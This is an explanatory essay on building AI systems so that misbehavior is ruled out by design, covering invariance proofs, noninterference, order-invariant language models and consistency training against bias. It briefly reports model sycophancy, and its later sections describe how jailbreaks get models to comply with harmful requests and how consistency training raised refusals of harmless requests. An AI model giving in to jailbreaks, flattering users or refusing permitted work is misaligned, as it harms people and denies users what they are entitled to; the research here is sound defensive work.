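# Can AI misbehavior be ruled out by design instead of trained away?

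## What does it mean for a behavior to be structurally impossible?

Developers usually train against unwanted behavior in an AI system, changing the examples, the reward or the loss (the error score that training reduces) until the behavior becomes rare. They can instead build the system so that the information the behavior depends on never reaches the part that would act on it. Computer-security researchers developed a version of this idea in the 1980s, and neural network theory has another, which grew out of the mathematics of symmetry. The approach suits only some behaviors, such as discrimination and privacy leaks. A hiring model can favor one group only if something in its input reveals the group, and a chatbot can leak a private record only if the record influenced it.

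Two programs that score résumés might both give every résumé anyone tries the same score whether the name on it is Emily or Lakisha. Engineers trained the first on résumés with the names swapped, penalizing it whenever the score changed, until the score mostly stopped changing. The second receives its résumés from a parser that deletes the name, so two résumés that differ only in the name reach it as identical files. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a working parser of this sort, which masks personal information and puts every résumé into a standard format before any model scores it.

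*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 language models screen job applicants when they can see the names. The models were given 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and were asked whether to offer each applicant a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial gap, favoring Black-coded names by 0.14 percentage points. Yet in 1,775 of the pairs, or 7.4%, it said yes to one applicant and no to the other. It chose the applicant with the White-coded name in 871 of those pairs and the one with the Black-coded name in 904, so the differences nearly canceled out. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White-coded names by 2.1 points but gave different answers in only 1,396 pairs, so by this count it was less sensitive to the name than GPT-5.4-mini.

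Some of those splits may reflect the particular name more than the race it suggests, and a few may be noise, since hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting. Still, a model can react to names all the time and produce equal rates for each group, which researchers call demographic parity.

### Invariance

The stricter property is invariance: the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, give the standard definition. A function f is invariant under a set of transformations G if

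f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

Here x is a résumé, f is the scorer, and g replaces the applicant's name with another. The property fails if even one résumé gets a different score when the name is changed.

An equivalent condition is more useful to an engineer. Let T(x) be the résumé x with its name removed. Swapping names doesn't change T(x), and two résumés with the same T(x) differ at most by a name swap. (Mathematicians call a T with both properties a maximal invariant.) Then f is invariant exactly when some function h satisfies f(x) = h(T(x)). If such an h exists, f is invariant because T(g·x) = T(x), so h receives the same input before and after a swap. Conversely, if f is invariant, it gives the same score to any two résumés with the same T(x), since they differ at most by a name swap, and h can be defined to return that score.

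This argument holds for any h, whether it is a two-line formula or an enormous network, carefully trained or sabotaged. Bloem-Reddy and Teh treat an architecture as a class of functions, and the weights select one of them. If every function in the class has the form h(T(x)), training cannot select one that depends on the name. From here on, a guarantee *by construction* means a property that holds for every value the learned weights could take, or that follows from a proof about the training procedure.

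Language models usually draw their answers at random. Bloem-Reddy and Teh prove the matching result for random outputs under some technical conditions: the answer is a function of T(x) and of noise that is independent of the input. T(x) then determines the probability of each answer, though two runs on the same résumé may still give different answers.

### What a later step cannot recover

The same idea has a quantitative form in information theory. The mutual information between two quantities, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the drop in uncertainty about X, in bits, that comes from learning Y. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the data-processing inequality. If X → Y → Z is a chain, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y, then

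I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof is short when Z is computed from Y, so that Z = g(Y). Anyone who knows Y also knows g(Y), so adding g(Y) to Y changes nothing. Removing Y and leaving only g(Y) can raise the average uncertainty about X but cannot lower it. Xie writes in *Data-processing, Fano* that "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference," which means that no later step can recover what T discards.

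Suppose, for example, that applicants come equally from two groups and a name reveals the group with certainty, which is one bit of information. Each résumé also lists one of two colleges. Three quarters of one group went to North College, and three quarters of the other went to South. If the designers delete the names, the college still carries about 0.19 bits about the group, so no scorer, however capable, can produce a score containing more information about the group than that. Fano's inequality implies that any method of guessing the group from what is left will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. The college is a *proxy*, a permitted input from which someone can at least partly infer the attribute the designers meant to hide. Deleting the college too lowers the bound to zero, if nothing else in the résumé differs between the groups.

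The inequality applies only if the later component gets all its information through the earlier one. For example, the earlier component might add a random key bit to a secret bit and pass on just the last binary digit of the sum. That digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so on its own it carries no information about the secret. But a later component that also has the key can subtract it and recover the secret completely. Tulsiani works through the same arithmetic: two independent bits share no information, yet given their sum they share a full bit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the key supplies a second path and the components therefore don't form a chain. The same problem arises with any *hidden channel*, a route by which information passes although the design did not intend it to, such as when a parser deletes an applicant's name from a résumé but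 leaves it in the email address.

### Noninterference

Résumé scoring is a single calculation, but many systems run for a long time, take commands from several parties and keep a memory. For those systems, the relevant concept is *noninterference*, which comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users, using certain commands, does not interfere with another group if what the first group does with those commands has no effect on what the second can see. Their example is a file that did not exist at the start. If nobody's commands on the file may interfere with a given user, that user must always get the answer that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone has since written to it.

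Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, defines a secure machine by a test that compares two runs. In the first, the machine executes a full sequence of commands. In the second, it starts over and executes the same sequence without the commands from parties who must not influence a given observer. The machine is secure if, for every possible sequence, the observer gets the same result from both runs.

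Suppose Alice writes to a secret file, Bob may read only public files, and either can ask how much disk space is free. The disk holds 100 megabytes. After Alice writes one megabyte, Bob asks and is told that 99 are free, but with her command purged the answer would be 100. The machine therefore fails the test even though Bob never opened the secret file, and Alice can send him a message one bit at a time by writing or not writing. The machine would still satisfy an access rule that only lists who may open which file. Giving each user a fixed quota, and reporting only the free space within that user's own quota, prevents this leak.

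This is the same invariance equation, except that the input x is now a history of commands, g deletes the forbidden ones, and f gives what Bob sees.

### Where the constraint can go

An engineer has five places to put a constraint of this kind.

A network's architecture can make a behavior impossible. Bloem-Reddy and Teh discuss a design called Deep Sets, which processes each item in a list separately and then adds up the results. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the list cannot affect the output, whatever the weights are. Researchers have since tried to build the same property into language models.

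The constraint can apply to the inputs, as with the masked résumé. The model itself is ordinary, so the constraint depends entirely on whatever does the masking.

The constraint can also be placed on a channel inside the network, called an *information bottleneck*. If one part can pass another only one of eight messages, then by the data-processing inequality at most three bits get across, regardless of what either part has learned. But useful systems tend to need exceptions. Rushby describes an encryption device in which message bodies must pass through the cipher, while headers bypass it in plaintext because the network's switches have to read them. The headers then form a separate channel, and someone has to decide what it may carry.

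A fourth option is the system around the model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built a programming language for AI agents in which every value carries a label for where it came from, such as "secret" or "untrusted". The interpreter updates the labels at each step and stops a program that would break the policy. Their computer-checked proof establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written, and it holds even if the model is easily fooled.

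Finally, a guarantee can apply to the training procedure. Differentially private training puts a mathematical bound on how much any one training record can change the probability of producing any particular model. Because the proof is about the procedure, nobody has to inspect the resulting weights.

That last case and *training-based mitigation* both alter training, but mitigation lowers the rate of a behavior by changing the data, the loss or the reward, without proof that the behavior is absent. Instructions in a prompt don't provide that proof either. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports on four models that had prompts telling them to avoid bias. The models behaved well on a simpler prompt, but when the researchers added realistic details about the employer (its name, its location, and text about its culture from a public careers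 page), all four became biased, by up to 11% in favor of interviewing Black candidates.

### Why testing does not yield the same claim

Testing can lower the upper limit on the trained scorer's failure rate, but no number of clean trials can bring it to zero. Suppose the scorer goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean a thousand failures for a service that screens a million applications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, gives the general rule that after n trials with no events, the upper limit is 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials.

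Independence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit came from 6,006 job postings, four from each. Pairs from the same posting aren't independent evidence, so the researchers had to account for that in their error bars.

The bigger problem is that the calculation covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an adversary does not draw at random. If one input in a billion makes the system fail, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites strings of meaningless text, found by automated search, that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The paper also proves that training on finitely many forms of a request cannot guarantee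 the same behavior on the endless other forms, such as another language, another encoding or added junk text, unless something in the architecture ties them together.

A trained network might be invariant even if good behavior on a finite sample doesn't prove it. When there are few enough inputs to try every one, as with a fixed list of names on a single fixed résumé, exhaustive testing of a deterministic scorer settles whether it is invariant. Testing can also reveal problems that proofs can't, such as a parser that misses names written in capital letters.

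### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

Which property exactly does the design guarantee? Under which assumptions? And does that property cover the harm people care about?

For the masked scorer, the guarantee is that changing an applicant's name does not change the decision. This is narrower than "the decision does not depend on race". The guarantee assumes that the parser removes the name everywhere it appears and that the scorer cannot get it from another source. Even when the guarantee holds, the parser does not protect an applicant who loses out for having attended a college that mostly one group attends.

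The guarantees of more elaborate systems also have limits. Garby and colleagues' theorem is "termination-insensitive", which means that secret or untrusted data may still influence whether a program finishes. They also warn that, in general, "a flow-tracking guarantee holds only where the tracking reaches". In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded from their theory anything users learn outside the system. They also excluded the proxy problem, where someone infers forbidden information from permitted information.

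Goguen and Meseguer split the work into four stages: find out what a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They noted that only the last stage is purely mathematical. For the résumé parser, that verification takes one line. But a proof can't settle whether applicants need a scorer that ignores names or one that treats racial groups alike, because that question belongs to the first stage.

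## Can an invariance be built into a language model?

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the order of the options changes. The right answer doesn't depend on the order, so a designer should want a model whose answer doesn't either. Designers can build a language model that has this property for every value of its weights.

The problem is smaller in recent models but has not disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to every question in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, to A, then to B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 percentage points depending on the letter. GPT-5.2's varied by only 2.2 points in that setting, but by 20.8 points on Chinese questions with a different prompt. Models that reason at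 length before answering varied least. As in the hiring audit, these differences can be small even when individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out over thousands of questions.

The flaw matters beyond exams because developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that such judges prefer the first answer up to 75% of the time. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists other inputs whose order shouldn't matter, such as the facts in a long prompt.

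### How order gets into a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. To find the weights, a layer first computes a score for every pair of tokens i and j:

Z_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

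Here x_i and x_j are the two tokens' lists of numbers, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is a fixed scaling factor. The layer then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

A_ij = M_ij exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k M_ik exp(Z_ik)

M is the attention mask. Its entry for tokens i and j is 1 if token i can attend to (use information from) token j, and 0 if it can't.

If M is 1 everywhere, these formulas don't use a token's position in the text. A weighted average also doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the mechanism alone can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers therefore add order information in two ways. Positional encoding mixes each token's position number into its list of numbers or into the score. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which suits a model that writes from left to right.

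Deleting the position numbers closes only one of these routes. Under the causal mask, the first token attends to one token, the second to two and the third to three, so the number of tokens a token can attend to still indicates its position. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that the causal mask alone is enough to reconstruct the complete order of the input.

### Set-LLM's four changes

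Egressy and Stühmer start from a pretrained model and make four changes. The first removes the sequential position numbers. The second replaces the causal mask with a *prefix mask*, which lets all prompt tokens attend to one another, while response tokens still attend only to the prompt and to earlier parts of the response. After these two changes, the model treats the whole prompt as a bag of words, so the order of the options can no longer affect the answer, but the order of the words can't either.

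The other two changes restore the word order without restoring the order of the options. *Set position encoding* numbers ordinary text consecutively but starts every option from the same number. For example, if the question fills positions 0 to 7, each option begins at position 8. After the options, the numbering jumps ahead by their total number of tokens. That total is the same in every order, so the position numbers of the text that follows don't change.

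This still leaves an ambiguity. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and a question about which city the speaker prefers. A second prompt has the same question but the facts are "Paris is awful" and "London is great". "Paris" and "London" share a position number, and so do "great" and "awful", so the two prompts consist of the same tokens at the same positions. If every token can attend to every other, the model must give both prompts the same answer.

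The last change, the *set mask*, fixes this by blocking attention between tokens in different items of the same set. "Great" can then draw on "Paris" in one prompt and on "London" in the other, and the layer computes a different result for each. Information about one item can still reach another through the question, because the question's tokens can attend to every item and every item can attend to the question. The form in which it arrives doesn't depend on the items' order.

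### The proof

The proof relies on *equivariance*, a close relative of invariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define a network f as equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g and every input x. Instead of staying the same, an equivariant output changes in the same way as the input.

Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be the matrix that moves the rows when someone reorders the options. Each token keeps its position number when its option moves, so the new input is simply PX. The scores depend only on pairs of tokens, so Z becomes PZPᵀ. The mask depends only on whether two tokens belong to the same set and the same item, and moving whole items changes neither fact, so M becomes PMPᵀ. The weights A are computed from Z and M, so they become PAPᵀ. An attention layer outputs AXW_V, where W_V is another learned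 matrix. After the reordering its output is

(PAPᵀ)(PX)W_V = P(AXW_V),

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. This is the old output with its rows moved.

The remaining operations in a transformer process each token separately, so reordering their input rows reorders their output rows in the same way. The model generates its answer from the last layer's output at the end of the prompt, which lies outside the options and never moves. Equivariance in every layer therefore makes the answer invariant to the order of the options.

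The proof holds whatever values the learned matrices take, so the invariance is guaranteed by construction. In the notation used earlier for résumés, T(x) is now the question together with an unordered set of options, and every function the architecture can express has the form h(T(x)). Egressy and Stühmer write out the proof for absolute position numbers, whereas the models they tested use the differences between position numbers. The same argument works because each token keeps its position number when the options are reordered.

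### What happened to accuracy

Pretraining doesn't include these masks and position numbers, so a model needs some further training to work with them. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five base models (two of Google's Gemma models and three of Meta's Llama models) on four multiple-choice datasets with two to five options per question. A model's random-order score is its average accuracy over the possible orders of the options. Its adversarial-order score is the share of questions it answers correctly in every order.

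The results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, show what each change does.

| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge | Random order | Adversarial order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.20% | 23.72% |
| Position numbers removed | 35.70% | 14.76% |
| Causal mask also replaced | 32.08% | 32.08% |
| Set positions also added | 51.28% | 51.28% |
| Set mask also added (Set-LLM) | 57.76% | 57.76% |
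| Set-LLM with extra pretraining | 65.02% | 65.02% |
| Ordinary model, vote over all 24 orders | 58.87% | 58.87% |

The ordinary model answers more than half the questions correctly on average, but fewer than a quarter when an adversary chooses the order. Removing the position numbers lowers accuracy and leaves the model sensitive to order, as expected from the argument about the causal mask. Removing the causal mask as well makes the average and adversarial scores identical.

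Set-LLM's average accuracy is 2.56 points higher than the ordinary model's, but probably not because of invariance. Egressy and Stühmer also tested a model that kept ordinary position numbers and changed only the mask, letting the prompt's tokens attend in both directions. It scored 57.62% on average and 27.47% under adversarial orders. So attention in both directions accounts for nearly all of the gain in average accuracy, and the set positions and set mask account for the gain in the worst case. The extra pretraining, on about 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, helped Set-LLM much more than it helped the ordinary model. With that pretraining, the ordinary model reached 56.32% on average and 26.88% under adversarial orders.

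With the extra pretraining, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version across all five base models in all 20 comparisons under adversarial orders and in 18 of 20 under random ones. One exception was Gemma 7B on CommonsenseQA, where Set-LLM scored 84.93% and the ordinary version 85.45%. Each question in that dataset has five options, and so 120 possible orders, of which the researchers tried 24. Set-LLM's proof covers the other 96, while the ordinary models' true worst case is at least as bad as the one reported.

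The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only multiple-choice questions. They don't show whether a much larger model would keep its general abilities after the same change.

Making a model exactly invariant can also make it less accurate. Set-Based Prompting, a method from 2024, makes an existing model invariant without training. It stops the segments of the input from attending to one another. Yoon and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. With the method, the model scored 42.5% with 10 documents and 14.1% with 30, wherever the right document was. The unmodified model scored between 50% and 56% throughout.

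### Voting and sorting

One way to get the same invariance without changing the model's internals is to run the model on every order of the options and combine the results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) averages the probability that the model gives each option over all the orders and chooses the option with the highest average. The averages don't depend on the order the user supplies, because the procedure always uses the same set of orders.

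Voting works with any model, including one that a developer can reach only over the internet. With voting, the ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B scored 58.87% on ARC-Challenge, slightly more than Set-LLM without extra pretraining. But voting over every order of k options takes k! runs, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Guda and colleagues save up to 54.4% of the tokens by processing the question once and reusing the result for every order, which reduces the computation per run but not the number of runs. Trying only the rotations of the list takes k runs, but Egressy and Stühmer point out that this doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order.

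Egressy and Stühmer count votes instead of averaging probabilities, so they also need a rule for ties, which they break at random. Two runs can therefore give different answers to the same question, although the chance of each answer doesn't depend on the order.

A method that needs much less compute is to sort the options alphabetically before the model receives them. This takes one line of code and one run, and it gives exact invariance to the options' order with any deterministic model. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general technique, *canonicalization*, which maps all equivalent inputs to one standard form.

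However, a model that favors whatever comes first will now favor options that come early in the alphabet, and anyone who writes the options can exploit this by changing their spelling. Set-LLM gives the same guarantee that the user's ordering doesn't matter, since both systems compute some h(T(x)). Its advantage is that no option occupies the first position, so the base model's preference for that position has no effect.

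### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that reordering the options changes only their positions. Labels break this assumption because they reveal the order. If the prompt lists "(0) Paris" and "(1) London", swapping the cities produces "(0) London" and "(1) Paris", which are different strings. One of the four datasets numbered its options this way, so Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers and had the model answer with the option's text. Many benchmarks, including MMLU, ask for a letter instead.

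The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, so (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. Attention adds up contributions from many tokens, and reordering the input can change the order in which the hardware adds them. The differences are tiny, but they build up from layer to layer and can change a close decision.

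Egressy and Stühmer trained their models in bfloat16 but evaluated them in 32-bit arithmetic, which they call crucial for invariance in practice, and saw no inconsistencies. 32-bit arithmetic also rounds numbers, though much more finely, so their evidence for invariance in the running system is only that they observed no failures. The higher precision also slows each run by a constant factor.

Rounding had a larger effect on PINE, an earlier method that arranges the segments of an input by how similar they are to one another. Yoon and colleagues found that with 30 documents, rounding to bfloat16 left only 17.3 distinct similarity values on average. The documents' original order could then decide ties, even though PINE was designed to rule out its influence.

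Finally, the designer has to mark which parts of a prompt form a set. The proof applies to whatever the designer marks, so if that includes the steps of a recipe, the model will ignore their order just as reliably. The model will also treat a list of retrieved documents as ordinary ordered text unless the designer marks it as a set.

### When order sometimes matters

In real lists, the order often matters for only some of the items. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the option "None of the above" makes sense only in the last place. Yoon and colleagues designed a system for such cases that combines an invariant model, RoToR, with a router that decides when to use it.

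RoToR needs no training. It sorts the input segments into a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and arranges them in a ring. When the model processes a segment, RoToR assigns position numbers as if that segment came last and the others came before it in ring order. Every segment can then draw on all the others, as the last segment can in an ordinary model. The position numbers depend on the segments' text, not on the order in which the user supplied them, so the kind of similarity ties that caused problems for PINE arise only if two segments are identical.

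With Llama 3.1 8B and 30 documents, RoToR answered between 59.0% and 59.5% of questions correctly, depending on where the right document was. Sorting in reverse alphabetical order gave 57.4% to 58.2%, so the arbitrary choice of sorting rule has some effect. An exactly invariant system would have scored the same wherever the right document was, but the scores varied slightly, by as much as 1.8 points with 20 documents. Something in the running system still depended on the order, and rounding is one possible cause.

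On MMLU, which contains many order-sensitive questions, RoToR averaged 62.8% over reorderings, compared with 65.5% for the model it was built on. Yoon and colleagues therefore added *Selective Routing*, which has both models answer the question, adds 0.2 to the original model's confidence, and picks the answer with the higher confidence. This raised the average to 65.7%, about the same as the original model's.

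But this also gave up the guarantee. The original model's answer and confidence both depend on the order, so the combined system's answer can too. The standard deviation of its accuracy across orderings was 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the original model and 0.7 for RoToR alone. So the router recovered the accuracy by mostly using the order-sensitive model.

Set-LLM allows a more selective exception because it accepts prompts that mix sets with ordinary text. A designer could mark the first three options as a set and leave "None of the above" after them as plain text. Those three options would then be provably interchangeable, but a person or program would still have to recognize which options belong outside the set.

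### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

Set-LLM belongs to an old family of designs. Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues used in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes, apply the same small filter at every place in an image, so shifting the image shifts the filter's output by the same amount. Deep Sets, the order-independent design mentioned earlier, followed in 2017. Other researchers built networks that are equivariant to rotations and reflections. These networks suit chemistry and physics because a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces.

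The alternative is *data augmentation*, which means training an unconstrained network on transformed copies of the data, such as rotated molecules, until it has approximately learned the symmetry. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" encouraged this approach by arguing that general methods with more computation tend to overtake hand-designed structure. Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built in, but AlphaFold 3 replaced it with augmentation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list several later scientific models that also use augmentation instead of built-in symmetry.

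Controlled comparisons have mostly favored building the symmetry in. Brehmer and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, one equivariant and one unconstrained, to predict how rigid objects move and collide. When data was scarce, augmentation closed most of the gap between them, provided the unconstrained model could train on the data enough times. But the equivariant model did better at every compute budget they tried, over a thousandfold range. They measured compute in theoretical operations, though, and two models with equal counts could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

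Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, then fitted a power law relating error to computation, L = F·C^(−γ). The exponent γ was 0.142 for an unconstrained network and 0.403 for the one with the richest built-in symmetry. This means that ten times the computation reduces the unconstrained network's error by about 28% and the symmetric network's by about 60%. Training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry left its exponent unchanged. However, the networks differ in more than their symmetry, and the experiments were on an academic scale.

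Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, reached a different conclusion on a closely related task. They found that networks without built-in rotational symmetry could match or beat constrained ones in accuracy and speed when trained on large datasets. The two results can both be right because the unconstrained networks were different. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain one, partly because ordinary transformers became unstable in their tests, while Bigi and colleagues put considerable work into a transformer-based design.

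Even so, Bigi and colleagues kept one symmetry built in, so that the order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference. Brehmer and colleagues built the same symmetry into both of their transformers. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies a network would need to learn each symmetry. Rotations take about 20,000 copies, which is feasible with a large dataset, but reorderings of 30 neighboring atoms take 30!, or more than 10³². For a language model, the same count gives only 24 orders for four answer options, which training could easily cover, but more than 10¹⁸ for 20 retrieved documents. The count is only a rough guide, because a network may generalize to orders that were not in its training data.

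Building this kind of symmetry into models that work with tables may not reduce their accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined pretrained models that make predictions from tables, where the order of the columns usually means nothing. One of them, Mitra, has no positional encoding and is exactly invariant to column order. Most of the others could gain the invariances they lacked without losing accuracy on benchmarks.

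Enforcing a symmetry that holds only approximately, as with a list that sometimes ends in "None of the above", can do harm once there is enough data to learn the exceptions. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) proves that, in one mathematical setting, the fully symmetric network is best below a critical number of training examples and the network with no symmetry is best above it. If the exceptions follow a pattern, a partly symmetric network can outperform both.

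Most of this debate is about accuracy, but a network can be accurate without being exactly symmetric. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, rotated small clusters of atoms to check whether the predictions of 64 pretrained models rotated with them. All 64 have small reported errors on standard tests. Families with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98 out of 1, mostly with no deviation beyond rounding noise. Models that had to learn it from data, including two from the family that Bigi and colleagues scaled up, scored 0.000. The scale is strict, and a model that scores near zero can still be useful. Bigi and colleagues show that averaging predictions over a grid of rotations removes a large part of the error, much as voting does for answer options. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation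 across the symmetry group* (2026) found the same split in small experiments. Augmentation over every rotation closed the gap in task performance but never made the network exactly equivariant.

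## Can training produce the same invariance?

Set-LLM's designers could build in order invariance because they knew exactly which changes to the prompt shouldn't matter. Other irrelevant cues are harder to specify. For example, a user can reveal an opinion in many ways, often in the same sentence as the question, so there is no obvious set of tokens to mask. Developers usually try to train the invariance instead.

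The usual method trains the model on pairs of prompts. A clean prompt contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt adds a cue that shouldn't change the answer. The loss or reward penalizes the model for treating the two differently. This is training-based mitigation, since there is no proof that the invariance holds for prompts outside the training set.

### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used such pairs against sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A jailbreak is added text, such as an instruction to play an amoral character, that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

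In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes that answer, y, more likely after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

−log p(y | wrapped prompt).

Nobody has to write a correct answer. Irpan and colleagues' own method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the numbers h that the network computes for each token. It minimizes the squared distance

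‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The distance is an average over all layers, but only over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token made the model behave erratically.

The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sycophancy and jailbreak figures come from separate training runs.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids a wrong answer the user suggests | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
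|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but about 31 of the 1,068 test prompts still worked, and the model refused many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data to fix the refusals, but they didn't test this. Sycophancy fell further in some of the smaller models. Gemma 2 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 70.4% of the time before training, 80.0% after BCT and 82.4% after ACT.

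### Deleting the user's opinion instead

If a program removed the user's opinion before the model received the prompt, the answer would be exactly invariant to that opinion. This works like the masked résumé, with T(x) being the question alone. But the program would have to find the opinion in free text, and Irpan and colleagues call this kind of unwrapping impractical for jailbreaks. Training avoids the problem because developers make the wrapped prompts from clean ones, so they never need to unwrap a real user's prompt.

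Irpan and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to deletion. While Gemma 2 2B processed a wrapped prompt, they replaced its internal numbers, at every layer and every prompt token, with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Replacing the numbers at a single layer gave 65%. ACT, which trains the model to produce the clean numbers without any replacement, gave 64%, about two fifths of the way from 49% to 86%.

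Even at 86%, the model gets some answers wrong, and Irpan and colleagues offer two explanations. The model sometimes picks the suggested answer through its own error, as it would if the prompt contained no opinion. The researchers also stopped overwriting once the model began to respond, so from then on it could draw on the opinion in the prompt. Actually deleting the opinion would close this hidden channel.

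Users are sometimes right, and deleting their suggestions discards the good ones too. A trained model could in principle do better by following good suggestions and ignoring bad ones.

### Moving the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether training can produce this invariance in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. The first, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), trains the model's attention patterns to match on prompts with and without a suggested answer. The second uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested letter equally often whether or not the prompt suggests it.

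None of the four methods taught the models to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one. The trained models therefore lost much of the benefit of correct suggestions, as they would if suggestions were deleted, but without the guarantee of invariance that deletion provides.

Gupta and colleagues had placed every training suggestion before the question, so they also tried moving it. They measured harmful cue-following, which means switching from a right answer to the suggested wrong one. Among suggestions that had been about equally persuasive before training, ACT removed 82% of Llama's harmful cue-following if the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% if it came after them. When the suggestion was at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less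 than a tenth on both models, and BCT slightly increased harmful cue-following in Llama. The reinforcement-learning method's effect on Llama depended much less on position.

Training BCT on suggestions in all four tested positions made it work on suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama this halved its effect on suggestions at the front.

Training weakened the models' dependence on suggestions, but most of the remaining errors still used the same route through the network as before. An earlier study had identified a few attention heads (the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights) that carry suggestions to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

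Later training can strengthen the influence of suggestions again. After 125 steps of further training on harmless instructions, all the consistency-trained models followed suggestions more. The original models did too, so consistency training may not be unusually fragile. A guarantee built into a model's design would still hold after such training.

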